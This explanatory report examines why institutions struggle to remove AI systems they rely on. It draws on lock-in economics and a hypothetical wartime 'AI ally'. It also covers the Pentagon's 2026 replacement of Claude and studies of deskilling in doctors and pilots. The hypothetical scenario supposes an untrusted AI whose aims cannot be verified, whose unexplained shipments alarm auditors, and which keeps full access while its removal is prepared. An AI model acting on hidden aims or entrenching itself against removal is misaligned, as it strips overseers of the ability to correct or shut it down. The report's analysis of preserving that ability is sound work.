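# Whether an institution can remove an AI system it has come to depend on

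## Why an institution may be unable to give up an AI it relies on

An institution depends on an AI system when it can no longer do some part of its work without it. This dependence tends to build up through steps that each make sense at the time, as the staff who used to do the work move to other jobs and programmers rewrite the surrounding software to suit the new system. Economists and political scientists studied the same process in typewriters, railways and political institutions long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Dependence becomes a serious problem when the institution has reason to remove the system.

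Suppose a government at war, short of staff and losing ground, gives an AI system three jobs. The system plans supplies, choosing which depot sends what and by which road. It sorts intelligence, cutting tens of thousands of intercepted messages a day to a few hundred for human analysts to read. It also runs the payroll for 800,000 soldiers, including allowances, transfers and death benefits. Officials do not fully trust the system because they cannot check whether it shares their aims, but they approve its use because the enemy is forty miles from the capital. The system is an AI ally, meaning an AI system that a human faction enlists against its rivals despite not fully trusting it. Two years later the government wins. By then its auditors have found shipments that nobody can explain, and the cabinet wants to remove the system.

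The cabinet has the legal power to cancel the contract, revoke the system's credentials and send an engineer to cut the power, but none of these steps would get flour to a garrison by Thursday. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an organisation may keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The analysis is conceptual and does not draw on cases; the nearest real one is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2026. The paper also lists what keeps removal possible: independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures. The government in the scenario had a fallback in the first month of the war, when its old supply staff were still in the building, but lost it in the third month when it sent them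 to the front.

Taking a function back from an AI can mean replacement, which gives the function to another system or to people, or abandonment, which ends the function once the AI is gone. A rival AI may be the fastest replacement, but a government that could not verify the first system's aims will probably have the same trouble with the second. Giving the work to people avoids this problem, but only if enough of them still know how to do it. They may not, because of deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has done it for them. Researchers have tried to measure this loss in doctors, pilots and students. The government cannot abandon the payroll, but it might tolerate abandoning most of the intelligence work. After an armistice, it could read a tenth of the messages by hand and leave the rest unread. Because peace changes which functions matter, the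 victor may no longer need the function that is hardest to replace.

### How the cost of leaving grows

Path dependence means that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, and so affect which option is best now. The standard economic account is Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them, and showed that a market of sensible users can settle on the worse of two such technologies.

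*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces and criticises a small table by Arthur that shows how an institution could become unable to give up an AI it relies on. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten users who join. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first user, but its value rises by 3 for every ten. Here A stands for the AI ally, B for a human supply staff with ordinary software, and the users for a ministry's offices, which choose one after another.

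| Offices that have already chosen | Payoff from A, if all chose A | Payoff from B, if all had chosen B | Loss to an office that now picks B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 | 16 |

The first office chooses A because it gets 10 from A and would get only 4 from B, and every later office has a stronger reason to do the same. Past the thirtieth office, B would have been the better system for everyone had they all chosen it. After a hundred offices have chosen A, each gets 20 where it could have had 34, but an office that switches to B alone gets only 4. A subsidy of a little over 6 would have persuaded the first office to choose B, while the next office after the hundredth would need more than 16.

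Distrust of an AI slows its spread less than one might expect. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a fuller version of the model, in which users have different preferences and arrive in random order. An office that prefers B gets *b* + *r*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from B and *a* + *r*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from A, where *b* is larger than *a*, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of users each technology already has, and *r* is the value each additional user adds. The office chooses A once A's lead in users exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*r*. If an intelligence office rates its own analysts 6 points above the AI, and each other office using the AI adds half a point because records then arrive in one format, the office adopts the AI once it leads by more than 12 offices. After A's lead passes the threshold, even users who prefer B choose A, so the lead only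 widens, and a small tax or subsidy no longer has any effect.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept the arithmetic but deny that it describes much of the world. They argue that users who can foresee the later rows of the table would agree to adopt B together, that B's owner would pay early users to take it, and that a large enough user could switch without waiting for anyone. They apply this to the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) had made it the model case of an outcome decided by remote and partly accidental events. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that firms with many typists would have switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard if it had been much better, and that Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study that favoured it.

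The objection is strong for a government, which is about as large as a user can be and could order all hundred offices to switch to B. During the war, though, it may not have time, because B is less useful than A until thirty offices have built it up, and the government may have lost by then. Also, a ministry whose offices each decide how much to check the AI's output is closer to Arthur's crowd of users than to a single far-sighted buyer. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's argument to the delegation of work to AI, and models how people who each sensibly stop checking an AI's output can together end up with lower standards than any of them wanted. This result is theoretical, and Hila expects institutional rules to soften the effect.

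After the war the cabinet can order all the offices to switch at once, so no office has to risk moving first. B's payoff will still take months or years to reach 34, because much of the gain from wide use comes from people learning the work and fixing what goes wrong.

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) extends the argument from markets to political institutions. It uses "path dependence" more narrowly, for processes in which each step makes leaving harder, and adopts Arthur's four sources of increasing returns. All four appear in the scenario, and together they describe embedding, the process by which a system becomes part of an institution's procedures, software, staffing and training. The government pays a large set-up cost to connect the AI to every depot. Its officers learn through use which requests the system handles well. Contractors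 coordinate with the system by rearranging their invoices to match its format. Cadets stop applying for the supply course because everyone expects the system to stay, which makes it more likely to stay.

Pierson argues that politics corrects such processes less well than markets do. A firm with a bad supply system loses customers to firms with better ones, but a supply ministry has no competitor at home. Politicians also look a few years ahead at most, and the minister who pays for a replacement may have left office before it works. Formal rules favour whatever already exists, and people who gain authority from an arrangement can use it to defend the arrangement. His opponents Liebowitz and Margolis concede that the usual presumption of efficiency fails where a state or an army controls the proceeds, and that poor arrangements might last a long time there.

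The original decision may still have been right. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish avoidable errors from choices that were right on the information available but that people later regret. Handing supply to the AI with the enemy forty miles away was plausibly a choice of the second kind. Arthur's 1983 paper describes a similar sequence as the most common real case. Users adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, the conditions change, and by then people and machinery have adapted to the technology. One of his examples is Britain's railways, with a footnote citing Thorstein Veblen's mockery of their undersized goods wagons. But Liebowitz and Margolis cite later research by Van Vleck, which found that small coal wagons suited British conditions rather well. A system that looks outdated may be there for good reasons, and a cabinet should check for them before it attributes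 the system's survival to past decisions.

### What removal would cost

Switching cost is everything lost or spent in moving from one system to another, including money, time, errors and reduced output. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economic theory, describes how suppliers compete hard for the first sale, often at a low price, because a buyer who would find it hard to leave will pay more afterwards. The contract usually covers only the present, although both sides are trading years of services. If a company owns the AI ally, the government should therefore expect generous terms during the war and worse ones at the first renewal. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is seldom absolute. Lock-in here means that an institution keeps a system it would not choose afresh, because the losses from leaving are greater than those from staying. On that definition,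 a large enough danger in staying can always end lock-in.

For a government function, the switching cost has four parts, of which rebuilding is the most visible. Engineers must write new software, reconnect it to every depot and bank, and recover the records the old system kept in its own format. They must also work out the unwritten rules. If the AI has stocked three northern depots with twice the usual winter fuel, someone has to find out whether that was foresight or error before the new planners copy it.

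Recertification is the official testing and approval a replacement needs before it may run on secure or safety-critical systems. It can be more demanding for the replacement than it was for the AI ally, because the government waived the ally's tests in the first month of the war, while a replacement introduced in peacetime has to pass all of them. Extra money shortens this stage only a little if there are few qualified testers.

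An institution that removes an AI system has to retrain its staff, some to use a new system and others to do the task themselves. A supply officer who last planned a convoy by hand two years ago can probably recover the skill, but a recruit who joined since then never learned it, and the officers who could teach it may have left the service.

The transition gap is the period after removal in which a function is performed worse than before, or not at all. If the replacement payroll system gets 2 per cent of 800,000 accounts wrong, 16,000 soldiers receive the wrong pay each month. The harm depends on how much the lost output matters at the time, so supply planning errors that lose a battle in wartime may only delay deliveries after the armistice. Parallel running, which means operating the old system and its replacement together until the new one is shown to work, can shrink the gap. But the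 government then pays for two systems, and the one it distrusts keeps all its access while the government prepares to remove it.

The burden of removing an AI system depends on what replaces it. The largest part is recertification if the replacement is another AI, and retraining if people take over the work. Abandoning the work altogether avoids nearly all the rebuilding, testing and teaching, but makes the gap in service permanent. The cabinet has to weigh the total burden against the danger of keeping the system.

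### Why a war speeds embedding

War makes an AI harder to give up in several ways. Officials waive checks because the capital could fall before testing ends, so the AI enters secure networks without the documentation needed to replace it later. Staff are short, so clerks freed by the AI move to other work within days, whereas a peacetime ministry might have kept them on for a year as a precaution. Delay also helps rivals, since an enemy that has already automated its supply planning will have faster convoys throughout a six-month trial.

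Choosing in a hurry has effects that last long after the war. Farrell and Klemperer observe that when users choose in sequence, the earliest users' preferences count for too much because later users have to fit in with them. In the scenario, the earliest users are frightened officials planning only weeks ahead, but they are choosing the system that will be used for administration in peacetime.

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, is the best-known account of wartime arrangements that outlast their wars. Higgs argued that the American federal government grew through emergencies, above all the two world wars and the Depression. In each it took on new powers, and when the danger passed it gave up many of them but never all, so it stayed larger than before. He attributed much of this to people coming to regard a power as normal after living under it for some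 years.

One objection to Higgs is that governments give up many of their wartime powers after a victory. American federal spending fell from more than 40 per cent of national output near the end of the Second World War to about 12 per cent by 1948, and Washington had ended most rationing and price controls by then. Higgs never held that governments give nothing back, so his claim still holds, but it becomes a claim about which powers they keep. Congress introduced the withholding of income tax from wages in 1943, and it continued after the war. Employers had built it into their payrolls, and the Treasury had come to count on the steady income. Rationing needed constant policing, and most of the people it affected were glad to see it end. If that difference explains why withholding lasted and rationing did not, the AI that calculates soldiers' pay will be harder to remove than the AI that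 plans their convoys, because demobilisation ends most of the convoys anyway.

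## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude from its networks while it was using the model in a war against Iran. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the removal on 27 February and allowed six months for it. On 5 October, a little over seven months later, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. AI models from other companies had taken over the work.

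Like the cabinet in the scenario, the Pentagon had used an AI system for urgent work without keeping a fallback, and then decided that it could not trust the arrangement. But officials worried mainly that Anthropic might withhold or alter Claude, and gave much less thought to whether Claude had aims of its own.

### How Claude reached the classified networks

Claude reached the Pentagon through Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. The arrangement began in late 2024, according to the Washington Times (2026), and made Claude the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

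*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic. It lists the approvals that Anthropic and Claude received. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. That June, federal officials cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of the department.

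Claude had a narrow role at the Pentagon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, compared it to a chatbot. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

The Pentagon's most important use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform it uses to organise intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find and arrange satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

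A source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said Claude was mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran. He works at a think tank, so his figure is an informed outsider's indication of the scale.

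Many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were also built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters story in Military Times. To remove Claude, Palantir would have to install another model and then rebuild the parts of its software that depended on Claude.

### Why the Pentagon had no second model

In the second week of March 2026, after Hegseth had ordered the removal, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the negotiations with Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he explained the gap in a podcast interview by saying that the other AI companies had not pursued large customers as hard and had not sent engineers to work alongside them. Slow vetting probably helped Anthropic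 too, because a rival that applied a year later could expect a long wait for the same clearances.

Michael said the Pentagon became alarmed in early January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the software might fail or refuse in the next operation. He went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative.

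Having a single supplier also weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors to choose from, but he also threatened to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He would have had little reason to make that threat if another vendor could have taken over the classified work that week.

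Michael later said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him asking what would have happened if the Pentagon had chosen a model that then fell behind its competitors. His answer was to buy several models and let them compete. This protects against one company withdrawing or falling behind, but not against a fault that all the models share.

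### What the two sides wanted

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, and that a company should have no veto over military operations.

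On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts. Officials had previously used such measures against foreign companies. Michael's supporting memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

The evidence did not support that fear. Anthropic showed the District Court that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two bans existed only in the contract, and nothing in the software enforced them. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

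They fell back on a better argument, about future versions. A model that never changes soon becomes outdated, so the Pentagon would want newer ones, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted this reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". An institution can therefore fully control the copy it runs and still depend on the supplier for the next version.

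The courts reached different results because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under one of them, which covers sabotage by an adversary, and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other, a 2018 law that the majority read as requiring no bad motive. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose another vendor.

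### From the order to the announcement

President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and similar agencies had six months. About an hour after the announcement, Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the campaign.

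Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Many of these agencies could act quickly because staff reached Claude through a website or shared service that an administrator could switch off. In Maven, by contrast, Claude was part of the software that analysts used. This suggests that how long removal takes depends more on how deeply an institution has embedded a system than on how many people use it, although nobody has reported how much work the civilian agencies lost.

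Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued detailed instructions in a memo on 6 March (Lin's order dates it to 5 March). She gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a mission-critical activity with no viable alternative. The unit first had to submit a plan to reduce the risk.

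This exemption protected the functions that would have been most harmful to interrupt. It also gave units an awkward incentive to depend on Claude, since greater dependence strengthened their case for keeping it. A unit that had kept its old methods working could not qualify, because it had an alternative.

Many users did not want to give Claude up. A contractor told Reuters in March that IT staff hated the order because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to another company and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

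They had reason to hope for a settlement. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close". Pierson's point about expectations applies here, because people who think a system will stay or come back have less reason to prepare for its absence.

Other staff complied because, as one official said, nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, work that Claude had been doing. No other model was approved for the classified networks in early March, so an office there that obeyed immediately would have gone without one until a replacement was approved, a gap that slower offices avoided.

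OpenAI had announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order. On 1 May, nine weeks later, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. The agreements gave the Pentagon the several suppliers Michael wanted, but its staff still had to install and test the models.

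Meanwhile, the government was adopting a newer Anthropic model because it valued the model's capabilities, even though it distrusted the company. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April. It is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it, according to news reports in the court record. Michael said in May that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

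The 180 days ended on 2 September with the work unfinished. The next day, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was standing by the ban despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement.

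Michael gave a narrower account in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer would allow for other uses, perhaps including cyber defence with Mythos, but he did not name any. The designation was still in force then.

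### Whether Claude had already left Maven

On 10 September Michael also said that all the work in Maven had moved to other models "months ago". If so, Palantir had finished its part by about July, within five months of the order. But the people who spoke to the BBC said that Claude was still in wide use the week before the 5 October announcement, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several named Maven among the places where staff had used it.

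The two accounts can be partly reconciled. None of the BBC's sources said when Claude was last used inside Maven, so the late use may have been elsewhere. Michael may also have counted a workflow as moved once a new model could run it, even if analysts with access to both kept choosing Claude. He did not say what his 90 per cent measured. If it was a share of systems, the remaining 10 per cent could have included some of the busiest.

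Kahn's account is harder to reconcile with Michael's. She told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly, and that the time the Pentagon had taken showed that such systems are not "plug and play". If Maven had moved off Claude by July, something else must have caused the delay in September, which the Pentagon has not explained.

Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and was waiting for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so he had reason to present the removal as nearly complete. The BBC's sources, several of them anonymous, were contractors, former officials and others familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI, and each may have known only part of a very large department. Records of which model handled each query in Maven would settle the question, but neither side has published any. Both accounts imply that Claude was still running on some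 systems after the deadline of 2 September.

### The forecasts and the outcome

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, 27 February | A seamless transition within six months | A little over seven months, with some staff returning to Excel |
| Davies, 6 March | Removal within 180 days, by 2 September | Announced 33 days late |
| Joe Saunders, a contractor, in March | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system | Replacements working in Maven by about July, on Michael's account |
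| Michael, 10 September | The remaining tenth by the end of September | Announced on 5 October |

Hegseth was wrong about how smooth the change would be, but his date was off by only about five weeks. Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, was much too pessimistic if he meant the whole removal. Even if Michael was wrong about Maven, the Pentagon had replacements working across most of its classified systems in well under a year.

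This may be partly because Saunders was describing a different task. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and Palantir had already built and certified the platform around the model. A new model inside an approved platform may need less testing than an entirely new system. But the magazine also reported that any replacement would have to pass strict security reviews, and Kahn told it that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

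The Pentagon may instead have shortened the tests. It was at war, it had a public deadline, and the president had told the country that Claude wasn't needed. The Pentagon has not published which tests the new models passed or how long the tests took. If it did shorten them, it saved time on recertification by accepting more risk from the replacements, just as the government in the scenario waived its checks to bring in the AI ally.

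Banning Claude outright may also have sped up its removal. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. A total ban can be quicker than a selective one because nobody has to decide which uses are safe, but staff lose the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

### Whether the replacements were better, and what they cost

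Most opinions about quality came from people with a stake in the answer. Michael said in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, and he was comparing newly released models with one that the Pentagon had spent six months trying to remove and may not have kept up to date.

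But the contractor who described IT staff's anger told Reuters in March, before most of the replacements had arrived, that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A former senior defence official recalled concern inside the department about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

An anonymous official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government systems, which kept staff from building agents or connecting the AI to their email. Claude might have been almost as slow under the same restrictions, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model was better.

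None of these people cited a test that gave the old and new models the same military tasks. Such a test would also need to cover how people caught errors. Kahn warned that staff had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes and would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones. If Kahn is right, the first few months after a change are the most dangerous, even when the new model is more accurate overall.

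The new suppliers did not free the Pentagon from the restrictions that had started the dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These terms may differ from Anthropic's in detail and in who interprets them. The clearest gain from the removal was that no single company could now leave the classified networks without a model, but the Pentagon could have achieved this by adding suppliers while keeping Claude.

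The Pentagon has not published what the removal cost. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and said there was also a loss of productivity, but gave no figure for either. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, but that covers the whole platform across several agencies, and only part of the software needed rebuilding. Anthropic told the District Court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but this was a forecast of its own loss rather than the Pentagon's costs.

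Much of the expense probably fell on contractors and would not appear in a Pentagon budget. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts, disrupted work and members that had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon business. Some contractors had used Claude to write software they had already delivered, and did not know whether the ban covered it.

### Why the removal did not test working without AI

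The Pentagon showed that a very large institution can replace one AI model with others during a war, though it finished about five weeks late. Conditions were unusually good. Several companies already sold similar models and wanted the contracts. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude, and Anthropic could not interfere with the copies already installed. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it brought in the replacements, with little risk from Anthropic.

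The department came closest to working without AI when some offices went back to Excel for some tasks. Nobody reported how much slower or less accurate the manual work was. Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year when Hegseth gave his order, so most of the affected analysts had done their jobs without it fairly recently. If the department had used Claude for longer, more people would have had no experience of doing the work without it.

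Even experienced analysts could not simply have gone back to the old arrangement, because the workload had grown. Montgomery said AI was doing what used to take days of analysis, on a scale no earlier campaign had matched. Without another model, the Pentagon would have had to process far fewer than a thousand targets a day, or find and train enough analysts for a workload that people had never handled by hand.

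## What doctors, pilots and students could do without their tools

Whether people can take over from an AI system depends on how much of the skill they have kept. Researchers have studied this by testing people without the tools they had grown used to, and by comparing people who learned a task with and without AI. The results conflict on how much skill experienced people lose, but they show more consistently that beginners often fail to learn what the tool does for them.

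### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known study tested doctors who perform colonoscopies. They pass a camera through the colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. In a randomised trial, the tool was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre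 after the tool's arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a loss of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. With the tool on, their rate was 25.3%, no better than their unaided rate a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared AI-assisted detection with unaided detection that had already declined.

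After the tool arrived, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, said that cancers and large growths are easier to see. If the doctors lost any skill, it was probably the ability to spot small growths.

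### What else could explain the fall

The Polish study compared detection before and after the AI tool arrived, but it did not follow similar centres that never received the tool. It therefore cannot show that the tool caused the fall in detection, because something else that changed in the same months might have. If detection had also fallen at centres without the tool, AI could not be the whole explanation.

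The centres also became busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that the doctors might have found growths less often because they were busier and more tired.

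Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged the suspension as a possible cause. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered this omission important because inspection time can strongly affect detection. Those times would have helped distinguish hurried work from lost skill. The mix of patients does not obviously explain the fall, since the second group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

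Siddique also pointed out that the best performers seemed to lose the most. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%. But a centre that scores unusually well in one three-month period has often been partly lucky, and will tend to score closer to the average in the next whether or not it introduces an AI tool. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

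Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. An institution that removes its AI would need to teach doctors who no longer recognise a flat growth, but those who have only stopped searching carefully, because the tool usually marks the growths, can start again. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues supports the change of habits, at least in part, because doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had the tool.

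In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as a reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande and colleagues argued that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it would need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the tool off. In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that better trials would have to establish whether the effect was real.

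### Later colonoscopy studies

A trial in Norway came closer to testing removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from the Polish study, which Mori had also worked on.

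| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived (Poland) or left (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, unaided detection did not change significantly between the first stage and the last for either the experienced or the less experienced doctors. Only the less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool.

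The trial was too small to rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall of five points to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian result is therefore weak evidence that experienced doctors keep their skill, though good evidence against a collapse.

Pedersen and colleagues offered an explanation for the difference between the two countries. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Doctors might keep the habit of relying on the tool while it is available and lose it once the tool is gone. If so, the Norwegian figures are the better guide for a ministry that plans to remove its AI completely.

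A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. These doctors also alternated between working with and without the tool, yet their unaided detection did not decline. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

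The detection rate may also be the wrong measure to track. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in two groups of equal size. They suspected that the tool drew doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the patients had probably differed in unmeasured ways. An institution that checks its staff only on what is easiest to count could miss such a change.

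### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). According to Inside Science, the researchers took the automation away in steps. They first turned off the autopilot, so the pilots steered by following the computer's instructions. Then they turned off those instructions too, and the pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. Finally, they shut everything off, and the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

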